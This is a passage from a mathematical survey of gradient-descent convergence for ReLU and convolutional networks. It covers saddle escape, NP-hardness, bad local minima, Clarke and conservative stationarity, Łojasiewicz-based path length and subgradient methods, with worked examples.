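Along the line through w*, the second derivative at the saddle is α = 2γ/k², which is positive and equals 0.659 for k = 2. To find the second derivative across that line, move from the saddle by a small distance y at right angles to it. The length r changes only by an amount of order y², and the saddle minimises the loss over r, so this change affects the loss only at order y⁴. The angle φ changes from 0 to about |y|/r. Since sin φ − φ cos φ ≈ φ³/3, the loss falls by about

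rφ³/(3πk) = |y|³/(3πkr²).

There is no y² term, so the second derivative with respect to y is zero. The Hessian has eigenvalue α with multiplicity 1 and eigenvalue 0 with multiplicity m − 1.

The cube arises because the two filters rarely respond together, and respond weakly when they do. When w is at a small angle φ from −w*, both ReLUs are positive only for inputs in a thin wedge, which has probability φ/(2π). Inputs in that wedge are nearly at right angles to both filters, so each response is at most of order φ and their product is at most of order φ². Multiplying by the probability gives φ³. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) expresses the same fact using the cosine c of the angle between w and w*. For unit vectors, the derivative of the kernel with respect to c is (π − arccos c)/(2π), which is zero only at c = −1, where the student points directly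 away from the teacher.

In two dimensions, the loss near the saddle behaves like x² − |y|³, which decreases as you move away from the line y = 0 on either side, so gradient descent reaches the saddle only from starting points on that line. The earlier example x² + y³ has the same kind of Hessian but decreases on only one side, and gradient descent reaches its saddle from a whole region of starting points. Because the stable manifold theorem uses only the Hessian, it can't separate these two cases. Its surface W has full dimension here, so the theorem doesn't exclude any starting points.

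### How long the escape takes

Gradient flow shows how slowly the weights leave the saddle. In polar coordinates, the angle changes at the rate −(1/r²)∂ℓ/∂φ. The derivative of sin φ − φ cos φ is φ sin φ, so

dφ/dt = φ sin φ/(πkr) ≈ φ²/(πkr) for small φ.

At a strict saddle with a negative eigenvalue −λ, the corresponding equation is dφ/dt = λφ, and the time from φ₀ to φ₁ is (1/λ) log(φ₁/φ₀). With φ² on the right-hand side, growth is much slower at first because the rate relative to φ is itself proportional to φ. If r stays near its value at the saddle, the time from φ₀ to φ₁ is

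πkr(1/φ₀ − 1/φ₁).

For k = 2 the saddle has r = 0.2415, so πkr ≈ 1.517. The table gives the time to reach φ = 1. For comparison, the last column gives the time at a strict saddle with λ = 0.659, whose downward curvature has the same size as this saddle's upward curvature.

| Starting angle φ₀ | Time at this saddle | Time at the strict saddle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 150 | 7.0 |
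| 0.001 | 1,516 | 10.5 |
| 0.0001 | 15,169 | 14.0 |

Starting from an angle ten times smaller makes the escape take about ten times as long here, but adds only 3.5 units of time at the strict saddle. One unit of time corresponds to 1/η steps of gradient descent, so escaping from φ = 0.01 takes about 1,500 steps with η = 0.1.

Such delays are rare when the starting point is random. If m = 2 and the starting direction is uniformly random, it lies within 0.01 radians of −w* with probability about 0.3%. For m = 3 the probability is about 0.0025%, and it keeps falling as the filter gets longer.

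### The proof that replaces the standard theorem

Brutzkus and Globerson start gradient descent at a random point on the unit sphere. For any δ > 0 and any ε below δ sin(πδ)/k, they prove that, for some step size, gradient descent reaches a loss of O(ε) within O(1/ε²) steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant in O(ε) includes a factor proportional to d.

**The angle to w* shrinks.** One step of gradient descent is

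wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηA) wₜ + (ηφₜ/(πk)) w*.

Since A ≤ α ≤ 1, the first coefficient is positive when η < 1. The second is positive unless φₜ = 0. Each step therefore multiplies w by a positive number and adds a positive multiple of w*, which turns w towards w*. For example, if k = 2, w* = (1, 0), w₀ = (0, 1) and η = 0.1, the gradient is (−0.25, 0.341). The next point is then (0.025, 0.966), and the angle to w* falls from 90° to 88.5°.

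Gradient descent from a starting point that is not exactly opposite w* therefore moves further from the opposite direction at every step and cannot converge to the saddle. From a starting point exactly opposite w*, it stays on that ray and converges to the saddle. So the starting points that lead to the saddle form a single half-line, which has measure zero when m ≥ 2. The proof does not have to examine preimages of this half-line because gradient descent never reaches it from any other starting point.

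**The length stays away from zero.** Convergence to w* also requires that the iterates keep clear of the kink. While w is more than 90° from w*, adding a multiple of w* can shorten it, but does not change its distance from the line through w*. The rescaling changes the length from r to

(1 − ηα)r + η(2β + (k/π) sin φ)/k²,

which is at least a weighted average of r and sin φ/(απ), so the new length is never below the smaller of the two. Once w is within 90° of w*, adding a multiple of w* can only lengthen it. For η < 1/2, combining the two phases gives

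rₜ ≥ min{r₀ sin φ₀, sin²φ₀/(απ), 1/8} at every step t.

**The gradient is Lipschitz along the path.** The gradient contains the term w/‖w‖, which differs by a fixed amount between points on opposite sides of the origin, however close together they are, so no single Lipschitz constant ℓ works everywhere. But every iterate lies in the half-plane that contains w₀ and is bounded by the line through the origin and w*. Where ‖w‖ ≥ M in this half-plane, the constant 1 + 3/M works. The line segment from one iterate to the next can pass closer to the origin than either endpoint, so the proof uses a smaller M.

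**The gradient becomes small.** With a Lipschitz constant ℓ along every segment, the usual inequality for a single step holds. Summing it with η = 1/ℓ gives

Σₜ ‖∇ℓ(wₜ)‖² ≤ 2ℓ·ℓ(w₀),

where ℓ(w₀) is the starting loss. Within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², some iterate must have a gradient of norm at most ε.

**A small gradient means that w is near w*.** The component of the gradient perpendicular to w has size φ sin φ/(πk). With probability at least 1 − δ, φ₀ ≥ πδ, and φ only grows from there. While w is 90° or more from w*, this component is therefore at least δ sin(πδ)/k, which exceeds ε. So a point where the gradient has norm at most ε must lie within 90° of w*. There, the same expression implies that the sine of the angle between w and w* is at most 2kε. The component along w then implies that the length of w is within O(ε) of 1. Since the loss is at most d‖w − w*‖², it is O(ε),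 and it stays O(ε) because every step lowers it.

The constants are loose. For k = 2 and δ = 0.1, the formulas give a Lipschitz constant of about 417, a step size of about 0.0024 and a bound of about 1.7 million steps even for the largest permitted ε. From φ = 0.1π and r = 1, gradient flow reaches φ = 1 in only five to six units of time, or a little over 2,000 steps of that size. Convergence near w* is also faster than the 1/ε² rate, because the Hessian there has only positive eigenvalues (α once and 1/k otherwise), so the distance to w* eventually shrinks geometrically.

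The permitted step size tends to zero with δ. Unlike the theorem of Lee and colleagues for strict saddles, this theorem therefore does not provide one step size that works for almost every initialisation. Its advantage is that it identifies the limit as the global minimum and bounds the number of steps.

### Arbitrary inputs make the problem NP-complete

The convergence result depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. Brutzkus and Globerson prove that, for every k ≥ 2 and an arbitrary input distribution, finding a filter with expected squared error below 1/(4k⁵d) is NP-complete, even when some filter fits all the labels exactly. Here d is the size of the set in the following construction.

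They translate a set-splitting problem into training data. The problem gives a set of d elements and up to (k − 1)d of its subsets. The task is to divide the elements into k groups so that no listed subset lies entirely within one group. The corresponding filter consists of k blocks of d weights, one block for each group. The inputs are arranged so that patch l picks out block l, and the network computes

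(1/k) Σₗ max(0, wₗ·v),

where wₗ is block l and v is a vector of zeros and ones. Each single element becomes an input with label 1/k, and each listed subset becomes an input with label 0.

For example, with elements 1, 2 and 3, subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and k = 2, the groups {1, 3} and {2} solve the problem. The matching blocks are (1, −3, 1) and (−3, 1, −3). Element 1 gives responses of 1 and −3, which average to 1/2 after the ReLU, as required. The subset {1, 2} gives −2 in both blocks, so the output is 0. In general, a block gives weight 1 to the elements of its group and −d to all others, so any subset with an element outside the group gets a negative response. Conversely, if a filter's error is small enough, assigning each element i to a group whose block gives it a weight above 1/(2k) solves the original problem.

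Brutzkus and Globerson compared the two kinds of input in an experiment. They took a set of 40 elements and 760 subsets of size 20, chosen so that the required division into two groups exists, and the construction turned these into 800 training examples. They then drew 800 Gaussian inputs and labelled them with the same w*. On each dataset they trained the network from a random normal start with AdaGrad, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size of each weight, using the best learning-rate schedule they found for that dataset.

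On the Gaussian data, training reached the global minimum and recovered w*. On the set-splitting data, it stalled at a training loss of about 0.06, which is high given that the zero filter has a loss of about 0.1. The Gaussian run also suggests that the convergence result, which is proved only for the population loss, carries over to a finite sample. The experiment tested only one set-splitting problem, so it illustrates the hardness theorem but does not show how common such failures are.

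Gaussian inputs are not the only easy case, despite the NP-completeness result. In *When is a Convolutional Filter Easy To Learn?*, Du, Lee and Tian (2017) point out that the hard examples use discrete distributions, and they prove convergence for some continuous non-Gaussian ones. Their conditions require the patches of an input to be very similar to one another, whereas the patches of Brutzkus and Globerson are independent. Gradient descent must also start closer to w* than the origin is, with a stricter limit when there are several patches. A random start in a small ball around the origin meets this condition with probability at least 1/4, and repeated restarts make success more likely. The guaranteed rate of progress falls towards zero as w approaches the direction opposite w*.

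### Overlapping patches create a bad local minimum

When patches overlap, as they do in most convolutional networks, the global guarantee fails even for Gaussian inputs. The counterexample of Brutzkus and Globerson has a filter of length 2 that moves along the input one entry at a time, so there are k = d − 1 patches. The teacher's filter is w* = (−a, a) for some a > 0. If the student starts with w₁ > 0 and w₂ < 0, gradient descent with any step size below 1/3 never changes either sign. The global minimum has the opposite signs, so gradient descent never reaches it. A uniformly random initial direction has w₁ > 0 and w₂ < 0 with probability 1/4.

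Because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the outputs of w* and −w* differ by the average of a(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) over the patches. With overlapping patches, the interior entries cancel, leaving a(x_d − x₁)/k, which is why −w* imitates w* so well here. The expected squared difference is ‖w*‖²/k², compared with ‖w*‖²/k for patches that do not overlap.

The lowest loss in the bad quadrant is slightly below this. It equals

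((2h + 1)/(2h + 2))·‖w*‖²/k², where h = (k² − 3k + 2)/π + √3(k − 1)/π + 2(k − 1)/3,

and the filter −(h/(h + 1))w* attains it. For k = 4 this is 0.058‖w*‖², while the zero filter has a loss of 0.205‖w*‖². The point is a genuine local minimum, so premise 5 fails and no theorem about avoiding saddles can help.

Brutzkus and Globerson ran gradient descent on more than 1,200 sampled teachers to see how often random starts fail in larger cases. They used 50 or 100 patches, filters of length 2, 8 or 16, and several amounts of overlap. For each setting, they drew 30 filters from each of three uniform distributions, with entries between −1 and 1, −2 and 0, or 0 and 2, and added several fixed filters such as all ones. They used 20 random starts for each teacher. They counted a run as a failure if the gradient stayed very small for 5,000 consecutive steps while the weights were away from the global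 minimum.

Every teacher had at least 3 successes in 20 runs, and the lowest observed success rate was 15%. From this, Brutzkus and Globerson estimate that a random start leads to the global minimum with probability at least 1/17, which is a 95% lower confidence bound for each teacher separately. If the true probability were 1/17, 50 independent restarts would all fail about 5% of the time. They do not prove that restarts suffice, and leave this to future work.

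A different update rule avoids the bad minimum altogether. Goel, Klivans and Meka (2018), in *Learning One Convolutional Layer with Overlapping Patches*, propose Convotron, which starts at w = 0 and, for each example, adds

η(y − f(x; w)) Σᵢ x[i]

to the filter. This is the usual stochastic gradient step without the ReLU's slope, which would drop every patch with a negative response. For any input distribution that is symmetric about the origin, E[max(0, u·x)(v·x)] is exactly half of E[(u·x)(v·x)]. The expected update is therefore a fixed matrix times w* − w, as in linear regression, and it has no kink, saddle or bad minimum to avoid. If that matrix has no eigenvalue too close to zero, the filter converges to w* with high probability, and common arrangements of overlapping patches meet this condition.

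Goel and colleagues also compared stochastic gradient descent with Convotron on overlapping patches, using the teacher filter (1, −1, 1, −1), scaled to length 1, and 50 random starts for each learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent succeeded in a small range of learning rates but failed in almost half the runs outside it. Convotron found a good solution whenever its learning rate was small enough. This shows that the failures come from gradient descent on the squared loss and not from the learning problem itself. They also prove that, with Gaussian inputs, a single patch that overlaps no other is enough to learn the filter, and they conclude that requiring no overlap is a strong assumption.

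### Finite samples and deeper networks

The theorem of Brutzkus and Globerson concerns the population loss, which assumes unlimited data. *Tight Sample Complexity of Learning One-hidden-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao and Gu, 2019) proves a result for n Gaussian examples with noisy labels and patches that do not overlap. Its method trains both the filter and the weights that combine the patches. It replaces the slope of the activation function with a constant and rescales the filter to length 1 after every step. If the starting point meets certain conditions, including that the filter is at an angle of less than 90° to w*, the error in the filter shrinks geometrically to order √((m + k)/n), up to logarithmic factors. Because the method changes the gradient, the theorem, like the one for Convotron, does not cover ordinary gradient descent.

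Less is known about networks with several convolutional layers, even when they have no activation function. *Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks* (2026) proves that gradient flow on the squared loss of such a network converges to a critical point from every starting point. This establishes the convergence in premise 4 for gradient flow, but the critical point need not be a global minimum.

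## Stationary points where the loss has no gradient, and whether training settles at one

Premise 1 requires the loss to have second derivatives everywhere, and premise 4 requires the iterates to converge. A ReLU loss has no gradient at a kink, so "converges to a critical point" is undefined there without a substitute for the condition ∇L = 0. Whether training converges at all is a separate question, which depends on the length of the training path and whether the weights stay bounded.

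### Where the kinks are

A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons outputs Σᵢ hᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x), where wᵢ is the vector of input weights of neuron i and hᵢ is its output weight. On a finite sample, the loss can have a kink only on the boundaries wᵢ·xⱼ = 0, where the input weights of some neuron i are at right angles to some training input xⱼ. In each region between these boundaries, every ReLU stays either on or off for each input, so the squared loss is a polynomial in the weights.

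The boundaries, where a neuron's weight vector is perpendicular to a training input, have measure zero. A random start almost surely misses them, but training can still end up on one. *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (Wu, Şimşek and Ged, 2025) reports an experiment with 50 hidden neurons and five inputs, which gives 250 boundaries. The weight vectors of one group of neurons turned until they were perpendicular to the input (0.7, 1) and then stayed there.

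The population loss has far fewer kinks. If the inputs have a density, then for any wᵢ ≠ 0 the inputs with wᵢ·x = 0 have probability zero, and averaging removes the kinks they cause. At wᵢ = 0 every input is at the kink of the ReLU, so the population loss can still have a kink there. This is why the loss of Brutzkus and Globerson is differentiable everywhere except at the origin.

### The Clarke subdifferential

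If a loss L is Lipschitz within each bounded region, it has a gradient at almost every point. The *Clarke subdifferential* ∂L(w) is defined even where L has no gradient. It is the set of all limits of gradients ∇L(w₁), ∇L(w₂), … at differentiable points that approach w, together with all weighted averages of these limits. Where the gradient is continuous, ∂L(w) contains only ∇L(w). A point w is *Clarke stationary* if ∂L(w) contains zero.

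For |x|, the gradient is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so the Clarke subdifferential at zero is the interval [−1, 1]. It contains zero, as it should at a minimum. For −|x|, the two gradients swap sides but the interval is the same, so the maximum at zero also counts as stationary. Gradient descent does not stall near this maximum. With step size 0.1, an iterate starting at 10⁻⁶ moves right by 0.1 at every step and reaches 1 in ten steps, while escaping the strict saddle of x² − y² from the same distance took 76 steps.

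Every local maximum is Clarke stationary. This includes the local maximum at the origin in Brutzkus and Globerson's loss, even though the loss decreases in every direction from that point.

### What automatic differentiation returns at a kink

Training software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to one elementary operation after another. Where an operation has a kink, the software needs a fixed convention for the slope. PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, which lies in ReLU's Clarke subdifferential there, [0, 1]. But when the chain rule combines several operations, the result can lie outside the Clarke subdifferential of the whole function.

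Two ReLU neurons can produce the output max(0, w) − max(0, −w), which equals w. With the label 1, the loss is (w − 1)², a smooth parabola whose derivative at w = 0 is −2. Automatic differentiation sets both ReLU slopes to zero there, so it returns 0 instead of −2, and training that starts exactly at w = 0 never moves.

Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, give a definition that accommodates such errors. A *conservative field* for L assigns to each w a non-empty, closed and bounded set D(w), and these sets must contain the limits of their own elements as w varies. The main condition is a chain rule along paths. For every absolutely continuous path w(t), and at almost every time t,

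dL(w(t))/dt = ⟨v, dw/dt⟩ for all v in D(w(t)).

In the example, D(0) = {−2, 0} and D(w) = {2(w − 1)} elsewhere form a conservative field. When a path is at w = 0 with zero velocity, both elements of D(0) give the correct rate of change of the loss, which is zero. The times when a path passes through w = 0 with nonzero velocity are isolated, so they have measure zero. The wrong value in D(0) therefore does not affect the change in loss along a path.

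Bolte and Pauwels prove that automatic differentiation returns an element of a conservative field, as long as the slope used for each elementary operation comes from a conservative field for that operation. The sum and chain rules hold for conservative fields but can fail for the Clarke subdifferential. Every conservative field of a function equals its gradient almost everywhere. If a function has a conservative field, its Clarke subdifferential is the smallest one whose sets are convex.

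The extra generality also adds spurious stationary points. In the two-neuron example, D(0) contains zero, so w = 0 counts as stationary even though the true derivative there is −2.

### Slopes in every direction

Wu and colleagues use a stricter definition to exclude points such as the maximum of −|x|. They call w stationary if the one-sided derivative

lim (L(w + εv) − L(w))/ε, as ε falls to zero,

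is at least zero for every direction v. Such *directional stationary points* are always Clarke stationary, but the converse fails. The origin qualifies for |x|, where both slopes are 1, and not for −|x|, where both are −1.

Gradient descent can converge to a point that the stricter definition does not count as stationary. Wu and colleagues give the example of a function equal to x² for x ≤ 0 and −x for x > 0. Starting from the left, gradient descent with a small step approaches zero and never crosses it, although the function decreases immediately to the right. They argue that such cases have probability zero, because the slope on the left must be exactly zero.

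However, the one-weight population loss from the first section does have this shape. For negative w, the student and the teacher respond to inputs of opposite sign, so the loss has no term linear in w and its left slope at w = 0 is 0. With a step size below 1, gradient descent converges to w = 0 from every negative start, and the loss stays at or above 1/2.

| Function | Clarke stationary at 0 | Directionally stationary at 0 | Gradient descent near 0 |
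|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | yes | yes | stays within one step of 0 |
| −\|x\| | yes | no | leaves at constant speed |
| one-weight population loss | yes | no | converges to 0 from the left, leaves on the right |

### Escape neurons

For finite samples and inputs of at least two dimensions, Wu and colleagues use the directional slopes to separate local minima from other stationary points. Take a network with one output and the loss ½Σⱼ eⱼ², where eⱼ is the output on input xⱼ minus its label. Let v be a unit vector at right angles to wᵢ, or any unit vector if wᵢ = 0. Define

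Rᵢ(v) = Σⱼ eⱼ (v·xⱼ),

where the sum covers the inputs on which neuron i is active after a tiny move of wᵢ along v. The slope of the loss in that direction is hᵢRᵢ(v). A point is stationary if this slope is never negative and the derivatives with respect to hᵢ and to the length of wᵢ are zero for every neuron.

Neuron i is an *escape neuron* if hᵢRᵢ(v) = 0 but Rᵢ(v) ≠ 0 for some v. If the network has one output, this means hᵢ = 0, so the neuron contributes nothing to the output, but a small change to hᵢ would make the loss decrease along v.

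The theorem of Wu and colleagues says that a stationary point without escape neurons is a local minimum, and that with a single output the converse also holds. They prove it by expanding the loss to fourth order on each side of the boundaries. For a single output there is a shorter argument. Change each hᵢ by a small amount aᵢ, move each wᵢ by bᵢ ≥ 0 along a direction vᵢ, and change its length slightly if wᵢ ≠ 0. Because the point is stationary, most first-order terms cancel, and the loss changes by exactly

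Σᵢ (hᵢ + aᵢ) bᵢ Rᵢ(vᵢ) + ½Σⱼ δⱼ²,

where δⱼ is the change in the output on xⱼ.

Without escape neurons, the loss cannot fall. If hᵢ = 0, then Rᵢ(vᵢ) = 0 and the neuron's term vanishes. If hᵢ ≠ 0, a small aᵢ does not change the sign of hᵢ + aᵢ, so the term cannot be negative. If neuron i is an escape neuron, then for a fixed small bᵢ, choosing aᵢ with the opposite sign to Rᵢ(vᵢ) makes the first sum negative. That sum is proportional to aᵢ and the second to aᵢ², so the loss falls when aᵢ is small enough.

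With several outputs, the slope is a sum of such products, so it can be zero even when the individual products are not. The second sum may then outweigh the decrease. Local minima with escape neurons may therefore exist, though Wu and colleagues expect them to be rare.

For example, let the inputs be x₁ = (1, 0) with label 1 and x₂ = (0, 1) with label −1. A single neuron with w = (1, 0) and h = 1 fits x₁ and outputs 0 on x₂, so the errors are 0 and 1 and the loss is 1/2. The weight vector w is orthogonal to x₂, so it lies on a kink. Turning w towards x₂ raises the loss at rate 1, and turning it away leaves the loss unchanged. R(v) is also zero in the direction away from x₂, so there is no escape neuron and the point is a local minimum. It is also a global minimum for one neuron, because a single neuron cannot produce outputs of both signs.

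Adding a second neuron that outputs zero leaves the loss at 1/2, but the kind of point depends on the new neuron's weights.

| Second neuron | Escape neuron? | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|
| w = (0, 0), h = 0 | yes, with v = (0, 1) | saddle |
| w = (−1, 0), h = 0 | yes, with v = (0, 1) | saddle |
| w = (−1, −1), h = 0 | no | local minimum |

In the first row, moving the new neuron to w = (0, b) and h = −a gives a loss of ½(1 − ab)², which is below 1/2 for small positive a and b. In the last row, the neuron is inactive on both inputs, and no small change can activate it. Two neurons can fit both labels exactly, for example when the second has w = (0, 1) and h = −1, so the local minimum in the last row is not global.

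In Wu and colleagues' training run, all weights started near 10⁻⁵ or below. The loss left two plateaus near steps 42,000 and 152,000, then settled on a third. Gradient flow keeps ‖wᵢ‖² − hᵢ² constant for each neuron, where wᵢ is its input weight vector and hᵢ its output weight. Because the initial weights were so small, any neuron with hᵢ near zero also has wᵢ near zero. The first two plateaus had some neurons with all weights near zero that were active on at least one input. The third had no such neurons, so it is a local minimum.

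With one output, every stationary point that is not a local minimum has a direction in which the loss falls at second order, much like a strict saddle, but this does not by itself prove that training avoids the point. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the function |x| + y|y|, which falls like −y² for negative y. If gradient descent starts at a positive y with a step size η below 1/4, it multiplies y by 1 − 2η at each step, so y never becomes negative.

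### Finite path length from the Łojasiewicz inequality

The Łojasiewicz inequality, introduced under premise 4, gives bounded gradient-flow paths a finite length, as follows. Suppose the path is bounded. It then comes arbitrarily close to some point w* again and again, and since the loss never rises, it falls to L(w*). Write u = L(w(t)) − L(w*), so that the inequality near w* reads ‖∇L‖ ≥ m uᵃ with a < 1. Since du/dt = −‖∇L‖²,

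d(u¹⁻ᵃ)/dt = −(1 − a) u⁻ᵃ ‖∇L‖² ≤ −(1 − a) m ‖∇L‖.

The speed of the path is ‖∇L‖, so integrating gives

remaining length ≤ u¹⁻ᵃ / ((1 − a)m).

Once the path is close enough to w* and u is small enough, the remaining length is too short for the path to leave the region where the inequality holds. A path of finite length has a limit, which must be w*. For the loss w⁴, the inequality holds with a = 3/4 and m = 4, and the length bound equals |w|, the exact distance to the minimum.

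The inequality holds for analytic functions because they cannot be arbitrarily flat without being constant. In one variable, a non-constant analytic function satisfies L(w) − L(w*) ≈ c(w − w*)ᵖ near w* for some whole number p. Its derivative is then of order |w − w*|ᵖ⁻¹, so the inequality holds with a = 1 − 1/p. Łojasiewicz proved the inequality for several variables.

A function is *semialgebraic* if finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe its graph. Finite-sample squared losses of ReLU networks are semialgebraic because they consist of finitely many polynomial pieces. The following sketch assumes a smooth semialgebraic loss. Let g(u) be the smallest gradient norm near w* among points whose loss is u above L(w*). Then g is also semialgebraic, so for small u it behaves like a constant times uᵃ. The points with the smallest gradient form a bounded semialgebraic curve,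 which has finite length. Along that curve the loss changes by at most g(u) per unit length, so the length is at least ∫ du/g(u). The integral must therefore be finite, which requires a < 1.

Both classes belong to a larger family of *tame* functions, whose graphs within any ball are *definable*. A set is definable if it belongs to a fixed collection that is closed under the usual set operations and projections, and in which every subset of the real line is a finite union of points and intervals. One such collection contains the graph of the exponential function, so it covers networks that combine ReLU with sigmoid activations or logistic losses.

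Bolte and Pauwels extend the finite-length result to definable functions with kinks. They replace the gradient with a definable conservative field D, and uᵃ with a more general function of u. Every bounded path with −dw/dt in the convex hull of D(w) has finite length and converges. Gradient flow on a ReLU loss over a finite sample therefore converges whenever its path is bounded.

### A flow that circles for ever

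Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005) gave an explicit formula, in polar coordinates (r, θ), for a "Mexican hat" function of the kind mentioned in the first section. With s = 1 − r², it is

L = e^(−1/s) [1 − A sin(θ − 1/s)], where A = 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + s⁴),

for r < 1, and L = 0 for r ≥ 1. It has derivatives of every order away from the origin, and rounding it off there would not affect the path below. On the spiral θ = 1/s, gradient flow gives

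dr/dt = 2rs² e^(−1/s)/(4r⁴ + s⁴) and dθ/dt = 4r² e^(−1/s)/(4r⁴ + s⁴).

Dividing the two gives dθ/dr = 2r/s², which is the derivative of 1/s with respect to r. A path that starts on the spiral therefore stays on it. As r rises towards 1, θ = 1/s grows without limit, so the path circles forever just inside the unit circle.

Every point of that circle is a global minimum, so the loss converges to its lowest value even though the weights do not converge. The angle grows roughly like log t, so each turn takes about e^(2π) ≈ 535 times as long as the one before. Near the circle, the gradient norm along the path is about equal to the loss, so the Łojasiewicz inequality would need the exponent a = 1, which it excludes.

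### Weights that run to infinity

The finite-length argument starts from a bounded path, and no version of the Łojasiewicz inequality near individual points supplies one. A small ReLU network shows how boundedness can fail. Let two neurons share one trainable weight w ≥ 1 and output

max(0, wx) − max(0, wx − 1).

This is a ramp that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/w and then stays level. Let x be uniform on [−1, 1], with label 1 for positive x and 0 otherwise. The network errs only on the ramp, and its population loss is

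½∫₀^(1/w) (1 − wx)² dx = 1/(6w).

This loss is semialgebraic but has no minimum. Gradient flow satisfies dw/dt = 1/(6w²), so w³ = 1 + t/2 when it starts from w = 1. The weight reaches 10 at about t = 2,000 and 100 at about t = 2,000,000. The loss and the gradient both tend to zero while the weight diverges. On a finite sample, gradient flow on the same network would stop, because the loss is zero once 1/w is no larger than the smallest positive input.

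Jentzen and Riekert (2021), in *On the existence of global minima and convergence analyses for gradient descent methods…*, study gradient flow on the population loss of ReLU networks of any depth. They prove that if the target function and the input density are piecewise polynomial, every gradient-flow path that does not diverge to infinity converges at a polynomial rate to a critical point, defined in a generalised sense that allows kinks. For networks with one hidden layer and one-dimensional input, they also prove that a global minimum exists whenever the target is Lipschitz. This existence result does not cover the step function in the ramp example, which is not Lipschitz.

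For some networks, a conserved quantity keeps the path bounded. Gradient flow on (ab − 1)², whose minima ab = 1 extend to infinity, keeps a² − b² constant. The loss never rises, so the product ab stays bounded. The two weights therefore cannot both become large, and neither can grow without the other because a² − b² is fixed.

*Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks* uses the same idea for convolutional networks without activation functions. Scaling one layer up and another down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, so gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared norms of any two filters constant. If the training inputs span the whole input space, the loss also bounds the single filter that the layers combine into.

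The remaining step is to show that the separate filters cannot be large while their combination is small. The proof treats each filter as the coefficients of a polynomial, so combining layers multiplies the polynomials. For example, the filters (a, b) and (c, d) with stride 1 combine to (ac, ad + bc, bd), the coefficients of (a + bx)(c + dx). The proof then splits the product into linear factors of controlled size, which shows that a bound on its coefficients also bounds the product of the filter norms. Because the differences are fixed, every filter is then bounded, and the Łojasiewicz inequality implies that training converges to a limit. The theorem covers the squared loss and several smooth alternatives, such as the log-cosh loss, but this proof relies on the condition on the training inputs.

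ReLU networks also have a conserved quantity, ‖wᵢ‖² − hᵢ², but the same argument does not apply because the loss bounds only the sum of the neurons' outputs, and large outputs of opposite sign can cancel. In the ramp example, the two neurons output wx and −(wx − 1) to the right of the ramp, and their sum is 1 however large w becomes.

### Gradient descent with shrinking steps

At a kink, gradient descent with a fixed step size may fail to converge even when gradient flow would. For example, on |x| with step size 0.1, gradient descent started at 0.03 alternates forever between 0.03 and −0.07. Convergence theorems for losses with kinks therefore usually let the step size tend to zero.

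Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, study the update

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − αₖ(yₖ + ξₖ), with yₖ in ∂L(wₖ),

where ξₖ is random noise with mean zero and controlled variance. The step sizes αₖ have an infinite sum, so the method can travel any distance, and their squares have a finite sum, which limits the accumulated noise. If L is locally Lipschitz and definable and the iterates stay bounded, then with probability one the loss values converge and every limit point is Clarke stationary. A limit point is a point to which some subsequence of the iterates converges. The result covers networks of any depth built from ReLU and other standard pieces. Earlier theorems did not cover even (1 − max(0, w))², the one-weight ReLU loss from the first section.

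The proof compares the iterates with continuous paths that satisfy dw/dt ∈ −∂L(w). As the steps shrink, the iterates follow such paths increasingly closely over any fixed length of time. The proof also requires the loss to fall along every such path that starts from a non-stationary point. This follows from a chain rule, which holds because the weight space of a definable loss splits into finitely many smooth pieces, such as the regions and boundaries of a ReLU loss. At almost every time, the path moves along the piece that contains it, and the differences between elements of ∂L(w) are perpendicular to that piece. All the elements therefore give the same rate of change of the loss along the path, and the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the shortest element.

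Some restriction on the loss is necessary. Davis and colleagues cite a Lipschitz function of one variable whose Clarke subdifferential is the same interval at every point, so the chain rule fails.

Their theorem assumes true Clarke subgradients, which automatic differentiation does not always return. Bolte and Pauwels prove the corresponding result for stochastic gradient descent on random batches, using the derivatives that software computes. They assume step sizes that shrink faster than 1/log k. If the iterates stay bounded, their limit points are almost surely stationary for the conservative field, and the loss has the same value at all of them. These limit points can include spurious stationary points that automatic differentiation introduces.

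Neither theorem proves that the iterates converge to a single point. Bolte and Pauwels conjecture that they do for definable losses. Both theorems also assume that the iterates stay bounded. Davis and colleagues point out that one can enforce this by confining the weights to a bounded set or by adding a penalty that grows fast enough, but the method then finds stationary points of the modified problem.

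## Avoiding saddles without a bound on how fast the gradient changes

Premise 2 requires a single constant ℓ that bounds how fast the gradient changes everywhere, and a step size below 1/ℓ. Even a loss that multiplies just two weights has no such constant. At a minimum of (ab − 1)², where ab = 1, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 2(a² + b²). The larger is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), and it grows without limit along the curve of minima. Considering only low-loss weights does not help, because the loss is zero on the whole curve. Brutzkus and Globerson handled a similar problem by bounding the gradient's rate of change along each training path, which required detailed knowledge of the path. Later proofs need no bound but exclude some exceptional step sizes.

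### How one step can collapse a region

The standard proof uses the bound to show that the gradient descent map G is non-singular. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, illustrate what can go wrong otherwise with a loss of one weight:

L(θ) = 0.5θ⁴ − 3θ² + 8 for |θ| ≤ 2, and L(θ) = θ² for |θ| > 2.

This loss has a local maximum at 0 and minima at ±√3. Outside [−2, 2] the gradient is 2θ, so a step with η = 0.5 sends every such θ to θ − θ = 0, the local maximum, where gradient descent stays. With η = 0.25, the step halves θ there, so intervals map to intervals and G is non-singular.

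Gradient descent can fail to converge even when its map is non-singular. The second derivative at ±√3 is 12, so with η = 0.25 the multiplier there is −2, and nearby iterates move away from the minimum. Starting from 4, the iterates go to 2 and then alternate between 1 and 2 forever. With η = 0.1, the iterates from the same start converge to √3.

### Why almost every step size works for smooth losses

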